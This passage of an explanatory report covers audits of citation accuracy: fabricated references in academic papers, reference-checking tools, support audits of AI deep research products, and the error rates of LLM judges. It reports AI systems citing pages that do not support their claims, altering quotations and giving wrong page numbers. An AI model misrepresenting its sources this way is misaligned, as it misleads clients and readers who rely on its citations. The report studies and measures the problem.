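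The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that called all 50 citations real would have scored 88%. So Naboulsi labelled another 150 citations, including many more fabricated ones. The combined check caught 57 of the 73 that he had labelled fabricated. After weighting to match the full set of citations, its overall accuracy was 72%, against 55% for calling everything real.

In this second sample, the judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and accepted a citation, but in only 48 of the 60 where it called a citation fabricated, so a fifth of those fabrication verdicts were false fails. The worst results came from citations that the databases had marked as real and the judge had never examined. Only 12 of 20 held up. Because that sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, but Naboulsi was worried enough to send 6,852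 such citations to the judge.

A database lookup can wrongly pass an invented source if it matches titles loosely, because many invented titles are similar to real ones. Denny and colleagues ran into the same problem with real references. They had to discard 450 of the 1,278 references their program first flagged because it had linked them to the wrong publication, usually one with a similar title.

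The judge also changed during Naboulsi's study. Partway through, the share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of questions had hardly changed. He had 500 earlier citations judged again with identical instructions, and about one verdict in six was different. The judge also could not open some pages. When it could not decide, it often reported that a publisher's site had refused access, especially for medical citations. Nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed with his hand labels.

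Ready-made reference checkers have similar problems. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had checked every reference by hand and found 33 to be bad, including references with wrong titles, authors or DOIs and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
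|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones. That might be tolerable in a document where a third of the references are bad. If only 10 in 1,000 are bad, a tool with RefChecker's results would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 500 good references, so only about one flag in fifty would be right. Many of the false alarms come from software that misreads the reference in the PDF. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited AI survey papers and examined 939 references that had failed an automated check. It attributed 78.5% of the failures to parsing errors and 16.4% to broken DOI links. Only 5.1% of the references appeared to cite sources that don't exist.

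A vendor's accuracy claim depends on what the vendor counts as a bad citation. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations. When Shi and colleagues tested it on 467 fake citations from real manuscripts, it caught 338, or 72%. Some of the difference may come from the researchers' stricter rule, which counts a citation as fake even if only the venue is wrong.

A client can use these tools to decide which references to look at first. Because of false fails, a person should confirm any reference that a tool flags as fabricated before anyone accuses the writer or withholds payment. False passes are harder to deal with, because nobody looks again at a reference that a tool has accepted. Checking a small random sample of accepted references by hand would give some idea of how many are false passes.

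### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers have run the same kinds of check on academic papers, which are public and mostly peer-reviewed. Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker and ran it on accepted papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and a security conference, USENIX Security. Probable fabrications usually made up less than 1% of references. In 2025, though, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two, and a few were in award-winning papers. Even a low rate of false references can affect many papers, because each paper cites many sources. If one reference in a thousand were false and the false ones were spread at random, about 5% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one.

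GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Shmatko and colleagues published 100 false references from 53 of those papers (1.1%), each confirmed by a person. The 1.1% is a minimum, because GPTZero says it found hundreds of false references and listed only 100. RefChecker's figure for the same conference and year is more than four times as high, even though it counts only papers with two or more likely fabrications. Some of these may be real works that the software failed to find. Russinovich and colleagues used a stricter definition than Badalova and Mayr, which should remove many of these false alarms, but it is hard to know how many remain.

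The chairs of ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 accepted papers for citing works that did not exist. Software had flagged suspicious citations during the final checks, and senior organisers confirmed them by hand. The rejected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. An earlier audit, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), covered papers from ACL and two related conferences. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of it, the share of papers with hallucinated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

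The 2026 audit in *The Lancet*, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, is far larger and found far lower rates. They scanned about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

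The low rates are probably largely due to which references the audit checked. It excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). A nonexistent paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Many other invented references would have been in the excluded 23%. Topaz and colleagues also estimated how many of their flags were correct, but not how many fabrications they had missed, a limitation that Practical Neurology points out.

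*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers much of the same literature with a different method. Its software searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references, with or without identifiers, and matched 95.1% of them. Many of the unmatched references were real, but they cited websites or other non-academic sources, or the software had misread their titles. The study therefore used the share of unmatched titles from before language models were widely used as a baseline, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used, Badalova and Mayr report the study's estimate as 0.27% of references in 2025, or about one in 370. The Lancet audit's figures come to one in 24,000 over its whole period.

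The two studies cover different periods, and fabrication was rising, but that cannot explain most of a gap this wide. The Lancet audit looked for individual false references and probably missed many. The title study estimated a total but could not identify which references were false, and its estimate would be too high if authors had also started citing more websites or reports since 2022. Such sources may partly explain its 1.91% rate for SSRN, a repository of working papers in law and the social sciences.

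The measured rate also depends on the years sampled. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, it found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them. The sample goes back to 2020, before most authors had access to a language model, so the average doesn't show the 81% rise in 2025.

None of these audits shows who or what invented a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes besides careless use of AI.

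### Why reviewers missed them

Ansari (2026) points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that three to five expert reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list. Some of the references should have been easy to catch just by reading the reference list, without opening any sources. One names its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and a few have XXXX in place of the last digits of the preprint number. Thirteen of the 100 references on GPTZero's list came from one paper.

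The simplest explanation is that most reviewers don't check references thoroughly. Rao and colleagues report that 77% of reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey said they don't. In the same survey, 87% of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% copied formatted references into their papers without checking them. The survey had only 97 respondents.

Reviewers also have less time for each paper. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that submissions to the main research track rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS did instruct its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and reviewers can catch them. ACL reviewers identified many non-existent references earlier in the process, and the organisers rejected those submissions. But most false references are harder to spot than one that lists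 John Doe as an author. Rao and colleagues report that Ansari classed two-thirds of the NeurIPS examples as total fabrications, and these typically name a plausible title on the right topic. Authors may also have added some after review, because reviewers read the submitted version and the audits covered the final one.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman, who covered GPTZero's findings for *Fortune*, that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference, much as Deloitte's staff did. That seems to have happened in at least one case. After GPTZero published its list, one team supplied the reference it had meant to give, a real paper with the same lead author as the false one but a quite different title. This defence would have to be checked case by case,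 and it doesn't help a reader who can't find the cited source.

Journals rarely correct papers that contain fabricated references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, although checking is cheap. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. A deep research tool that reads these papers can repeat their false references, so finding a work in another paper's reference list is weak evidence that it exists. The checker needs a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page, a library catalogue entry or the text.

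## What audits found when they opened the cited sources

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking that the source exists, perhaps five minutes for one citation and most of a day for a report with ninety. Researchers have therefore automated this check to measure how often AI systems cite real pages that don't support their claims.

### How a support audit works

Auditors split a report into claims, usually one per sentence, and pair each claim with the sources it cites. They then fetch the text of each source and judge whether it supports the claim. Because there are thousands of citations, they usually use an LLM to judge them and check a small sample of its verdicts by hand.

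In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) audited public search and deep research products using two grids for each answer. Both grids have a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it, whether or not the answer cites them there.

Venkit and colleagues give the example of an answer with seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations point to a source that supports the statement, so the answer's citation accuracy (their name for citation precision) is 4 out of 7, or 57%. Ten such citations were possible, and the answer used four of them, which they call a citation thoroughness of 40%. Six of the statements are relevant to the question, and one of those six has no support in any of the five sources.

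Thoroughness is a stricter measure than citation recall. It falls when two sources support the same sentence and the answer cites only one, even though the reader can still check the sentence.

### Links that open and pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models. The researchers work at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They took 130 research queries from two existing test sets and had each model search the web and write a report, with instructions about the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Ordinary software then picked out each sentence and its links, and fetched the linked pages. Every pair of sentence and link got three yes-or-no scores:

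- Link Works: does the address return readable content? Dead pages, refusals and timeouts fail.
- Relevant Content: is the page on the same topic as the sentence? An LLM judge decides.
- Fact Check: does the page bear out the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? An LLM judge decides this too.

The first column below gives the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations. The other three give the share of pairs that passed.

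| Model | Cited report produced | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
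| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 94% on whether links worked and above 80% on whether the cited pages were on topic, but between 39% and 77% on whether the pages supported the claims. A client who clicks a few links in a GPT-5 Mini report and skims the pages will nearly always find something that looks right, but in this audit fewer than two in five of those pages supported the sentence that cited them.

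Newer versions sometimes scored lower than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet improved by 7. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, came second overall.

The three open-weights models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a cited report. Their other scores cover only the reports they produced, so Pixtral's 51% doesn't mean it does better research than GPT-5.4.

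The success rates in the table may come from fewer than 130 queries per model. Haiku's rate is 83.3%, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All the other rates are also multiples of one-thirtieth, so the scores may be based on 30 queries per model, 60, or some other multiple of 30.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues noticed that the providers whose models cited most tended to have the lowest support scores. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited sentences, 1,272, and had the lowest score of the eleven models. With only three providers, the pattern could easily be chance, so they ran an experiment that changed only the maximum number of tool calls (steps in which a model uses a tool such as web search) for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

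| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The scores for links and topic stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues say that support fell by about 42% on average. The drop was 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. GPT-5.4 lost nearly four-fifths of its starting score, and Claude lost a little over a quarter.

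Most of the drop in GPT-5.4's score came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. It lost only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. Claude's score hardly changed after 50 calls.

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, since a model that has gathered more passages has more chances to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible and fits with links and topics holding steady, because a model that mixed up its sources would still be citing pages it had found. But more searching probably also produces longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment did not hold the length or content of the reports constant, so it can't separate the two explanations.

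The published tables also omit the number of citations behind each score. A report written after two tool calls probably has few, so Claude's 80% at that depth could be as few as four citations out of five. Another reason not to rely on the exact scores is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% in the main comparison, below its score at every depth in this experiment.

The audit measures whether the cited pages support the sentences in the report. A report based on two searches could score well and still miss most of what the client needed to know, so these findings are not a reason to ask for less research.

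### Failures that may belong to the audit

A citation may fail an automated audit because the writer cited the wrong page or because the audit made a mistake. Onweller and colleagues' method does not rule out audit mistakes.

The audit's software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that has no citation of its own, because models often cite one source for several sentences. If a paragraph has four sentences about a city's buses and a link after the last one, and the linked page supports only that last sentence, the audit records one pass and three failures, for a score of 25%. A person might instead say that the link is good and that three sentences lack a source. That is still a defect in the report, but it is a recall problem, and the audit counts it against precision.

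The audit also scores each link separately. If a sentence says a company has 4,000 employees and offices in nine countries, and cites one page for each fact, neither page supports the whole sentence. A strict judge would fail both links, even though the two pages together support it.

The Fact Check judge may also have seen only part of each page. For the topic score, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the Fact Check judge got more. If it got the same extract, it would fail any claim that rests on a table halfway through a long PDF, even if the model had read the table correctly.

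Fact Check fails a claim if the cited page contradicts it or doesn't contain it, or if the judge is uncertain. It is right to fail a claim that the page doesn't contain, because readers can't use the citation to check it. Counting "uncertain" as a failure is harder to defend, since the doubt may come from a badly extracted page or a technical subject. The standard for passing is lenient, since the page only has to be "consistent" with the claim, so some claims may pass even though the page doesn't establish them.

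Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't name the model or say how often they agreed with it, so the true support rate could be well above or below the published one.

The differences between models' pass rates are better evidence than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same rules. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 77% of the time, so the rules don't by themselves cause half of all citations to fail. Even so, a model that tends to put one link at the end of each paragraph will fail more often than one that cites every sentence. This could also make the effect of search depth look larger than it is, if GPT-5.4 wrote longer paragraphs when it had more material. Reading a hundred of the failed citations by hand and sorting them into wrong pages, missing citations and audit errors would do much to settle this.

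### Why the figures differ between audits

Venkit and colleagues found a similar spread with different systems. They put 303 questions to public products through their web pages, including 168 debate questions and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from 27 August 2025, and GPT-5 did most of the judging.

Among the deep research products, citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for You.com, 62% for Microsoft's Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. Venkit and colleagues summarise the range across systems as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5's ordinary web search mode scored 31% in the same table. The table lists Google's Gemini at 50%, while the accompanying text puts it at 40%. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 87.5% on three different measures, which looks like a mistake.

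If the GPT-5 figures are roughly right, the product built around a model matters as much as the model. GPT-5's deep research mode wrote far longer answers than its web search mode (142 statements against 35), attached more citations to each statement and was still much more accurate. This seems to conflict with Onweller and colleagues' finding that more research lowers support, but the two modes differ in more than the amount of searching. For example, a company can design a deep research product to track which page each fact came from.

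Venkit and colleagues left about 15% of web addresses out of their audit because the addresses led their software to a paywall or a missing page. They reasoned that users couldn't read those pages either. A stricter auditor would count them as failures, since the reader gets nothing from them.

An audit's findings depend even more on what it counts as a claim. Perplexity's deep research tool gave about one citation for every five statements, and 58% of those citations were accurate. But 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any source the tool listed. A client would think the report mediocre if they saw only the 58% figure, but would reject it if they saw only the 97.5% figure.

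*DREAM* (2026), another evaluation of deep research agents, included Hugging Face's Smolagents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent scored 58 on factuality but under 5 on citation integrity, mainly because it rarely attached its claims to particular sources. An audit of only the citations it gave could have produced a quite different result.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on medical questions. Its program, SourceCheckup, first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* The program writes the questions, splits each answer into statements and checks them against the sources the answer cites. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one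 unsupported statement. The answer-level figures are higher because a single unsupported statement is enough to count against an answer. If 30% of statements fail at random, only 17% of five-statement answers have every statement supported.

### What to do with partial support

Many cited sources support only part of the sentence that cites them. A page may give the same trend as the report but a different number, or confirm a drug's effect only in adults when the report says "patients". An auditor whose only categories are "supported" and "unsupported" has to count these partial matches as one or the other.

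*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had three open-weights models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answer unsolved biomedical questions with the help of ten research databases. The models gave 4,863 citations and invented only 0.7% of them. GLM-5.1 also judged, from the title and abstract, whether each real paper supported the claim, including papers it had cited itself. It judged that 37% supported the claim, 47% supported it partly and 16% did not support it. The pass rate is therefore 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it does not.

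The share in the middle box is uncertain. Jeong gives it as 46.7% in a table and 28.1% in the text. With a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, the share of unsupportive papers fell from 16% to 11%. A person without medical training who checked a small sample also flagged fewer citations than the models did.

In one clear failure, an answer included the roughly correct claim that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, and it named the right trial. But the identifier it gave leads to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. Checking only that the source exists would not have caught the error.

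Other evaluators are more lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train deep research agents, instructs its citation judge to pass a citation if the source supports "some key points of the statement" and to fail it only if the two are almost unrelated. Most of Jeong's middle box would pass under that rule, but much of it would probably fail under Onweller and colleagues' rule, which counts any detail missing from the page against the citation. A percentage for "supported citations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

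Some citation scores measure whether a report cites the right documents, without checking that those documents support its claims. In *DRACO* (2026), researchers at the search company Perplexity graded reports on 100 tasks adapted from its users' requests. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, and roughly five of these concern whether the report cites the right primary documents. On those criteria, Perplexity's own tool scored 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search 56%, Google's deep research tool 52% and OpenAI's 46%. The judge compares the report with the criteria, and the grading procedure has no step for fetching the cited pages, so a report could earn these points by linking to the right company filing while misstating its contents.

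Perplexity's win on its own test deserves some suspicion, although the researchers made the test harder for their product. They sampled requests where users had been unhappy with an earlier answer, and sent back for revision any task on which Perplexity's tool scored over 90%. The tool's overall score varied with the judge, from 50% with GPT-5.2 to 71% with Gemini 3 Pro and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ranked first with all three, but some of the lower rankings changed.

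### Models from summer 2026

All these audits cover models released before summer 2026. The closest thing to an audit of later models is *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-5.6 Sol (through OpenAI's Codex), Claude Opus 5 (through Claude Code) and Gemini 3.5 (through Google's NotebookLM) using 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. David Schultz had already published a review of the same articles, so the researchers knew what a good answer looked like.

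Each tool was given the articles as PDFs and asked for a database with one row per article, including a quotation and its page number. A script then searched the PDFs for every quotation. Codex gave 100 quotations, all word for word and on the right page. Claude gave 101, all word for word, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM also gave 101, but it altered the wording of 7, and more than half of the exact quotations were not on the page it gave.

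A tool can quote an article exactly without understanding it. The tools had to classify each article as either discussing the Spanish plume or only mentioning it. Of the 84 articles that only mention it, Claude classified 40% as discussing it, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A report based on those classifications could quote every article correctly and still make the literature seem much larger than it is.

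The tools then wrote reviews of the literature. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in them, and two specialists, who did not know which tool had written each review, rated their accuracy between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. NotebookLM used two direct quotations and got both wrong. One came from a referee's comment on the cited article's manuscript and does not appear in the article. One review described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so checking whether the sources supported that sentence would not have caught the error.

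These results are much better than Onweller and colleagues' figures, but the task was easier. The tools were given every article and could not use the web. They had to cite a source and page for every claim in the reviews, and could write that the sources did not establish something. The test shows that these models can cite carefully when given the sources and strict rules. It did not measure how often the cited sources support the claims in reports that the models research themselves on the open web.

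### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors get citations wrong too. Researchers have measured this in medicine since the 1980s by checking the references in published papers against the claims that cite them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations. "Quotation" here means any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words.

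An estimated 16.9% of quotations are wrong, with a plausible range of 14% to 20%. About half of these are major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one early study, for instance, the sources cited for the claim that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

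The rate has not improved in forty years. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put it at 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from a change in method. Many studies reported only the number of references, and authors often cite one reference several times, so Baethge and Jergas now estimate the missing number of quotations. This method lowers the rate for the 28 studies in the old analysis to 17.0%. The new figure could be too low, since the studies that needed no such estimate had an error rate of 21.5%. Results also vary so much between studies that a new study's rate could reasonably fall anywhere from 5% to 46%.

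The best AI systems appear to be not far behind human authors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 23% in Onweller and colleagues' audit, and GPT-5's deep research mode had a rate of 21% in Venkit and colleagues'. Most of the other systems failed between 30% and 60% of the time, two to four times the human rate.

But the studies of human authors used people who read the papers, usually two working independently, while the AI audits used models with the weaknesses described above. The closest match is between the major errors counted by Baethge and Jergas and the papers that Jeong found did not support the claim, since both measures concern medical literature and exclude partial support. The rates are 8% for human authors and 11% to 16% for the three open-weights models, a much smaller gap. None of the AI audits ran human-written reports through the same software, which would be the fairest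 comparison.

The human figures also come mostly from research articles in peer-reviewed journals. A consultant's report may have had no outside reviewer, and there is no comparable estimate for consultants' reports.

The OpenAI reports that Li and colleagues collected averaged 88 cited statements. If each statement had one citation, a report of that length would contain about 15 citation errors at the human rate, half of them minor, and about 46 at the rate Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.4.

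## Automated judges and sample sizes for the support check

Rao and colleagues counted an average of 113 links per report from Google's deep research tool. At an assumed five minutes per link, a person would need nearly nine and a half hours to check one such report against its sources. Five minutes is a fair guess for an ordinary claim. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked 344 difficult examples by hand and took about four minutes on each, with the source text already in front of them. Expert claims can take far longer. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepFact* that verifying a single claim from a deep research report can take hours.

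A language model can do the comparison for very little money. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, put the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $8.93 per thousand claims. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents it has looked up.) Their evidence passages were short, so checking whole web pages would cost more, but still much less than paying someone for a day. The client can also have a person read only some of the citations. Both shortcuts miss bad citations, but it is possible to estimate how many.

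### Testing judges on a report with planted errors

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight LLM judges on one long report covering 25 topics, from black holes to sourdough baking. They planted errors in about 60% of its claims, giving some a wrong date or a reversed cause and others a link to a real page about something else. The researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers and split the report into 624 claim-citation pairs with the same software as Onweller and colleagues, who also work there.

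For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether the page supported the claim's facts, for 1,248 decisions in total. To set the correct answers, six LLMs voted on every decision. A human reviewer then went through them all and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed.

One planted error concerns the Taylor series, a way of writing a mathematical function as a sum of simpler terms. The report calls it a finite sum and links to a free OpenStax calculus textbook. The citation passes the relevance check because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails the support check because the textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum. Only someone who read the definition would notice the one-word error.

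The false-pass rate is the share of bad citations that a judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good citations that it rejects. F1 combines both errors in one score, which is 1 for a perfect judge. It is twice the number of good citations passed, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number of bad citations passed and the number of good citations rejected.

The eight judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 on the support check. The margins of error all overlapped, so the test could not show that any judge was better than another, but it also did not show that they were equally good. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, had a source that supported the claim, and F1 depends heavily on how a judge treats those pairs. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

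Judges with nearly the same F1 made opposite mistakes. Leung and colleagues give the false-fail rates of two judges in figures, and their false-pass rates follow from the other published numbers:

| Judge | F1 on support | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Share of passed citations that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | about 14% | about 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | about 2% | about 84% |

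GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the good citations and accepted hardly any bad ones. GPT-5.4-mini accepted most of the good ones but also about 71 bad ones. A client who wants to catch bad citations would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, while one who has to investigate every rejection might prefer GPT-5.4-mini. The F1 score doesn't show this difference. The difference would also matter to a developer using the judge's verdicts as training rewards, the use Leung and colleagues had in mind.

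The test uses only one report with deliberate errors, and natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that voted on the correct answers. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on support, as one would expect if the labels favored them. On the disputed cases that the reviewer settled, Claude Opus's F1 on support fell to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.78. The reviewer also confirmed all 870 unanimous votes, and it is hard to know how many a person would have decided differently without seeing the votes.

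These error rates also matter for audits of real reports, because a judge that rejects many good citations will make the measured support rate too low. Onweller and colleagues measured a support rate of 48% for GPT-5.4 without naming their judge. If that judge made errors at GPT-5.4-mini's rates, the true figure would be about 50%. At GPT-OSS-120B's rates, it would be about 90%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because error rates from one adversarial report may not carry over to ordinary ones. But the two figures differ so much that a support rate means little unless the auditors also publish the judge's error rates.

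Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found a similar effect by experiment. They had five automated checkers grade the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker, and the higher rates came mostly from strict checkers rejecting good citations. When three of the checkers judged 300 cited sentences, they mostly agreed on which citations were fine, but another checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged. Goo and colleagues also warn against giving the checker only the beginning of a source, which raised the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

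### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

The main public test for this task is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a source text, such as a news article, meeting transcript or Wikipedia citation, and a human label for whether the text supports it. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims a checker passes and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The final score is the average over the eleven datasets.

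In November 2026 the five best published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All were decision models, which return a fixed answer such as "supported" with a probability and write no text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) then reported 79.51% for their own system, against 79.45% for the leader, nimble-v4-max. They calculate that their system's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two are tied. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its code private, but released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

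GauntletScore, a system at the top of the leaderboard, splits a claim into parts and asks two decision models about them. If both are confident that the source supports the claim, it accepts the claim. Otherwise it also asks a large general-purpose model and counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. The system kept 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its decision models, working alone, kept 89% and caught 67%.

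Splitting claims helped most with summaries of long news articles, where a mostly correct summary often has one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that dataset, while the decision model alone caught 21. Several of the extra catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. A client who uses an LLM judge can do the same by giving it single claims instead of whole paragraphs.

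All the leading systems scored about 60% on ExpertQA, the dataset most like a commissioned research report. It contains language models' answers to questions from experts in their own fields. The judges may be poor at such material, but the labels may also be unreliable. Huang and colleagues took 30 ExpertQA sentences on which their own checker and the dataset disagreed about whether the sentence was true. Experts who saw neither verdict agreed with the checker on 28.

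Seo and colleagues reviewed a set of 1,749 claims drawn largely from LLM-AggreFact and judged 6.7% of them mislabelled and 9.1% too ambiguous to label. Correcting the first group and removing the second raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 76 to 86 and moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second place to fifth. The new scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers looked only at claims where a model had disagreed with the label. Even so, when a judge scores near 80% on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, some of the missing points are due to faulty labels rather than the judge's mistakes.

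As in the audits, people follow different rules for doubtful cases. In Leung and colleagues' test, a claim failed if the page left it unverifiable. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) told the fact-checkers for *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about the news, to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it and to pass ambiguous claims.

### What the "passed" pile contains

Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 60 support their claims and 40 do not, and the client gives them all to GPT-6 Astra. Do Rosario and Atef tested that model on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, of which exactly 60% were supported. It passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims. It also rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones, or 26.6%. Applied to the 100 citations, those rates give:

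| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good citations | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Bad citations | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

About 11% of the citations the judge passed are bad, compared with 40% in the whole report. About one-third of the citations it failed are good, so the client should not treat them as a list of the writer's mistakes. If a person reads all 50 failed citations, which takes a little over four hours at five minutes each, they can restore the 16 good ones and have the writer remove the 34 bad ones. The report then has 66 citations, six of them bad, so reading half of the original citations has reduced the share of bad ones from 40% to 9%.

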